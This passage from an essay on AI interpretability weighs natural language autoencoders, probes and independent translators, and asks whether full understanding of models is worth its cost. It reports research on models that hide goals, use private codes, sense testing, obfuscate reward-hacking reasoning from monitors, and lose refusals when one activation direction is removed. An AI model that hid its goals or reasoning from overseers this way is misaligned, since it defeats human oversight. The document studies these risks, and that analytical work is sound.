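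Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of codes. These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on word choice or order, but they would probably miss a code like the red lantern, because a French description would still mention one. The two results are therefore compatible, and nobody yet knows how common codes like the red lantern are in the autoencoders for large models.

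### Has trust only moved to another opaque system?

The main objection to AI translators is that people who couldn't understand one neural network now have to rely on two or three. An autoencoder's verbaliser is as hard to explain as the model it describes. Durán and Jongsma raise a similar objection to using one program to explain another.

AI now does much of the testing as well. The researchers tested their autoencoders by having a Claude model investigate the version of Claude that had a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. Another Claude model graded its reports, and in a separate test, a third judged whether individual claims were true. The researchers checked the first grader against their own judgement on 22 reports. But if Claude models share a blind spot, each stage could pass on the same mistake.

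One reply is that a translator can be useful without being trustworthy, as long as people can check what it suggests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations suggested that, well before it replied, it was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. They could read these examples themselves, so they no longer had to trust the translator. Claude played a similar role in the Riemann proof, suggesting ideas that other methods could confirm.

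This reply covers problems that a translator reports, but not problems it leaves out. If a translator finds no sign of deception, there is nothing to check. That case matters more for safety, and it depends on how reliable the translator is.

#### Simpler checkers

A simple checker could test a translator's claims one by one, much as Lean's kernel tests each step of a proof. The reconstructor isn't good enough for this. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims.

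Dingeto instead used probes, which are simple enough to inspect. He first changed the target model's training so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. An adversary then rewrote the descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. Given one true claim and one lie, the probe rated the true claim higher 95% of the time. For a probe on a model without the special training, the figure was 51%, about chance.

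This is promising, but the model had only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the method protects only facts that someone chose in advance. A probe can check only the kind of claim it was built for, unlike Lean's kernel, which can check any step in any proof.

#### Independent translators

A private code works only between a verbaliser and a reconstructor that trained together. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had trained separately, the coded claims lost most of their effect, while true claims kept theirs. Testing descriptions on a separately trained reconstructor is therefore a good way to detect private codes.

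Agreement between translators is a weaker test for ordinary mistakes. Two translators that learned from the same Claude summaries may tend to invent the same sort of detail, and their agreement would then prove little. Translators would be more independent if different organisations built them from different starting material.

#### Models whose contents are known

Researchers can also test translators on models whose contents they already know. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers gave three versions of the same model identical text. A translator trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each version, so it couldn't have been guessing from the text.

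*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for information that a model has but doesn't normally report, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying this information from translations of a few of its activations than from the text itself.

The version of Claude with the hidden goal was a harder test. Earlier automated investigators had depended on access to its training data, but investigators with a natural language autoencoder could find the goal without it. The autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it began with the same knowledge, but its own training included none of the documents about the goal.

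Some questions have no known answer to check a translation against, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the translations changed when they altered things that should affect suspicion. When they rewrote 11 sets of tests to be more realistic, signs of suspicion in the translations became less common or stayed the same in every set. But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers had translated only 50 randomly chosen words or word fragments from each long response. Each translation is about 500 word fragments long, so translating everything a heavily used model does would take a lot of computation.

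These tests show that translators can reveal real information about a model. But a translator, like the Jacobian lens, covers one point in the computation at a time, so even a perfectly truthful one would give people partial transparency rather than full mechanistic understanding.

### What would settle it

A convincing test would extend the hidden-goal experiment to many models, including some with no hidden goal, and score claims the investigators wrote down in advance. Some of the hidden goals should come from training methods the translators' developers had never seen.

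The most important models to test would be those trained to act on a goal while keeping it out of the translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model might contain information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a secret behaviour, and they aren't sure a translator would detect it. If independent translators kept finding the goals these models were trained to hide, then finding no hidden goal in another model would be some evidence that it had none. If a model could learn to hide its goal from all of them, people would need a checker that doesn't depend on descriptions, which nobody has yet for large models.

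## Would complete human understanding be worth having?

Even if people could understand a large AI model completely, they might have better uses for the effort. The value of that understanding depends on what they want it for and whether something easier would serve the same purpose.

### Understanding as a means to something else

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the opacity of machine learning is the problem people think it is. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that people often call for interpretable systems because they want something else, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination. Interpreting the system is only one way to get these, so she thinks the usual debate mistakes "one possible solution" for "the problem itself".

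Suppose a bank worries that its lending model discriminates against women. The bank can rerun 10,000 past applications, changing only the applicant's sex, and count how many decisions change. It can also compare approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and debts, in case the model relies on something correlated with sex, such as part-time work. Neither test requires looking inside the model. If the results are bad, the bank can retrain the model and test it again.

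Krishnan also argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning for algorithms. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, lists several things people might want to understand, including the process that led to a prediction and the reasons that would justify it. The process and the reasons can be quite different. If someone asks a colleague why she gave an answer, hearing which of her neurons were firing doesn't help. Full mechanistic understanding likewise explains causes, so it might show exactly how a model came to reject a loan application without showing whether the rejection was justified.

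Her argument is convincing when people can state their goal and measure progress towards it directly, as the bank can. It is weaker for the failures that most worry safety researchers, because a model that can tell when it is being tested can make direct measurements misleading, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It also doesn't apply to goals that consist partly of understanding, such as giving a person a reason or explaining something in nature. Krishnan herself says that she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

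### Reasons owed to the people affected

Someone who is refused a loan may want to correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve her chances next time, all of which are hard without knowing roughly why the bank refused. Many people also think that anyone with power over others owes them reasons, even if the reasons won't change the result. A bank that replied "our model is right 97% of the time" would give her evidence that its decision was sound without telling her why it refused her.

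Amodei mentions mortgages as a case where the law keeps companies from using models they can't see inside, because lenders have to explain their decisions. But such laws usually require much less than an explanation of how the model works internally. For example, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons.

The EU's Court of Justice considered what a good explanation requires in a February 2025 ruling about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different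 data would have changed the result might be enough. The company would have to show any information it considered a trade secret to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

A company can produce that kind of explanation by rerunning its model. If the customer earned €1,500 a month and the model would have accepted her at €1,700, telling her so is truthful and useful even if nobody knows how the model works. But other changes might also have led the model to accept her. If the model uses 20 facts about her, the company could try changing 190 different pairs of them, then choose to tell her about the least embarrassing change that would have worked. Finding out which facts mattered most would require many reruns or some insight into the model.

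In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli thinks researchers are broadly right to put understandable explanations before complete ones, even if this makes the explanations somewhat less realistic. The court agrees with him about completeness but seems stricter about realism, since it asks for the principles the company actually applied.

The EU's AI Act also requires explanations. Under Article 13, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. If people believe that a significant decision based on such a system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), lets them ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the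 system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Lawmakers have postponed much of this, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, says the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 in regulated products. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 amendment didn't change any date it doesn't specifically address. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can use it before the rules for those systems apply.

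Explanations also matter to the wider public. When a government decides which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, voters can ask what its rules are. If it leaves the choice to a trained model, there may be no written rules, and even the responsible minister may not know which kinds of people the model tends to flag. The government could answer many of the public's questions by publishing the model's training data and its error rates for different groups. Someone would have to find the general pattern in the model's decisions to say what policy it is in effect applying, but they wouldn't have to explain every step of its computation.

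### Science without understanding

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who uses AI to design physics experiments, worries that computers will soon produce solutions physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America, and considers it unacceptable because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes an AI system that designed more than a dozen new detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In theory, the new designs are more sensitive than those that hundreds of researchers have developed over the past 20 to 30 years. Krenn and his collaborators analysed them for half a year. They could calculate what the designs would do but couldn't work out why they were better.

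In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn and other researchers imagined an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction. They thought scientists would still want to understand why those outcomes occur. Krenn and Champion borrow a definition of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who says that scientists understand something if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations. For example, anyone who knows that gas molecules move faster when they are hot can see why a sealed can might burst in a fire.

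This kind of understanding has practical uses. Krenn's group built a program called Theseus that presents its designs for quantum experiments as simplified graphs. One design produced entanglement, a link between particles that has no everyday equivalent, in a simple quantum system. The researchers immediately understood why it worked and extended the idea to more complicated systems. An oracle's answer to the original question wouldn't have shown them how to do that.

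Other scientists put reliability first. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, argued at a 2026 meeting of laureates that trust in AI begins with testing (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science*). He pointed out that researchers may find the conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully knowing why they work. The theoretical physicist David Sutherland told Malone that he considers being able to reproduce a result more important than interpreting the model behind it (*AI’s black box problem*).

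For many purposes, accurate predictions are enough. A chemist who needs only the shape of one protein can check AlphaFold's prediction in the laboratory. But people get predictions only for the questions they think to ask. The physicist Anne L'Huillier told the same meeting how atoms in intense laser fields gave off unexpected bursts of light. Simulations eventually reproduced the effect, but in her view physicists understood it only once they had a simplified model. The model let them picture extremely short pulses of light, which they then pursued in the laboratory. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) warns that as physicists use more black-box methods, they often give up simpler solutions and deeper understanding.

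L'Huillier's model was useful even though it left things out. Another laureate, William Phillips, wore a tie showing electrons circling a nucleus like planets. Physicists know this picture is wrong, but they keep using it because it helps them think. If scientific understanding often comes from simplified pictures, people seeking it have little reason to want a complete account of anything, including a neural network.

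Understanding a detector is also different from understanding the AI that designed it. Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside the AI is the best way to learn what it has discovered. They propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, draw diagrams and set exercises, since people learn from one another by talking, without examining each other's neurons. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes an AI system that takes a step in this direction by presenting its designs as computer code that researchers can follow.

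Interpretability is more useful when the discovery exists only inside the network. Amodei gives the example of models that predict DNA and protein data well but give biologists little insight, because the patterns they rely on are hard for people to understand. Even then, biologists would want to know about the patterns that reflect biology and could ignore the rest of the model.

Some people want to understand things for their own sake. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer point out in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026) that more people play chess now than ever, although computers play far better. Nobody thinks less of a marathon runner because a car is faster. They argue that science, too, is about more than useful results. These comparisons suggest that people would go on doing science for pleasure, but not that anyone would pay for it. Chess players mostly fund their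 own hobby, while taxpayers support much research in the hope of cures and new technology.

### Whether a model has feelings

Amodei also thinks opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient, or might be one day, and so whether they deserve rights. A model's output is poor evidence, because the model learned from human text full of descriptions of feelings. The sentence "I am afraid" might describe an internal state or just follow a pattern from that text. Researchers could better judge which if they could trace what caused the model to produce it.

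Even a complete account of how a model works wouldn't settle whether it is conscious, because people disagree about what consciousness requires. One theory is that a thought is conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. Someone who accepts this could look for a similar arrangement in a model, and a partial understanding of the model might be enough to check for it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body would not change their mind whatever researchers found in the network.

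### What else researchers could do with the time

The most obvious drawback of interpretability research is that it takes researchers' time away from other work. In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that most of what people want from the field could probably be done better in other ways. To study deception, for example, researchers could search for inputs that make a model misbehave, check its answers for consistency, or build small deceptive models to experiment on.

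A commenter on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough. Someone in the same discussion replied that this "proves too much", since one could defend almost any research that way. A critic of the DeepMind team's pragmatic approach later raised much the same objection as the commenter.

Segerie's case is mostly argument, because nobody has compared two equally good teams with the same budget, one using interpretability and one not. The results since 2023 are mixed. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests, but researchers who looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a problem that did not show up in its test results.

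A complete account probably takes much more work than a partial one. Suppose each round of research halves the unexplained part of a model, and every round takes the same effort. The first round explains 50%, while the seventh explains less than 1%. A biologist looking for new ideas, or a bank that has to give customers reasons for its decisions, would stop early. Someone who wanted to show that the model had no hidden goal would have to continue, because the goal could be in the last 1%.

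### Insights that make AI more capable or easier to misuse

Nate Soares wants people to understand AI far better before anyone builds powerful systems. But in 2023 he warned that successful interpretability research could become dangerous, because researchers who know how a model works may see how to build a more capable one. He still supported the research, but urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI's capabilities.

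*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford University, lists findings that have improved AI systems. One was the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. This led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Potts cites these findings to defend the field, but they are also some evidence for Soares's concern. They don't show how much faster AI has advanced as a result. Potts argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If he is right, companies would do much of this work even if safety researchers stopped.

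Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single pattern of activations controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. When they removed it, the models complied with harmful requests. People could already remove open models' safeguards with some extra training, so the discovery mainly made an existing form of misuse easier.

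Partial insight was enough in all these cases. Complete understanding might be more dangerous. Segerie thinks that anyone who could rewrite a model like GPT-4 as readable, modular code could improve it in many ways, perhaps to the point where AI systems improved themselves. This argument is untested because nobody has such code.

### The price of being readable

Studying a finished model doesn't reduce its performance, but restricting a model to make it easier to understand may. The loss can be close to zero for tabular data, where Rudin found simple models that were as accurate as opaque ones. But OpenAI's sparse networks became less capable, for a given size, as the researchers removed connections.

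In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model tended to mix languages in its written reasoning. When the developers rewarded it for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read, but its performance fell slightly. The loss in performance might be larger for newer models, which can do more without writing out their reasoning. It would presumably be larger still if developers required every part of a model to be readable, but nobody knows by how much.

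Rewards can also teach a model to look understandable without being so. Segerie quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it stopped writing them but continued to cheat. The same could happen with activations if developers trained a model to satisfy a probe. This problem arises when understanding is only partial, since a model could not hide anything from people who understood all of it.

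### When an explanation makes people too confident

Several experiments suggest that explanations can make people trust a system too much. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was right.

Even an explanation that leaves nothing out may not solve this problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to this in experiments where 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some could see everything the formula did, while others saw only its answers. People who could see all of a short formula were better at predicting its answers. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing when the formula was badly wrong, apparently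 because they had too much information to take in.

The formula was far simpler than a language model. The participants had no special training, so engineers who had studied a model for years would probably do better. But judges and loan applicants also need explanations, and they would have more in common with the participants.
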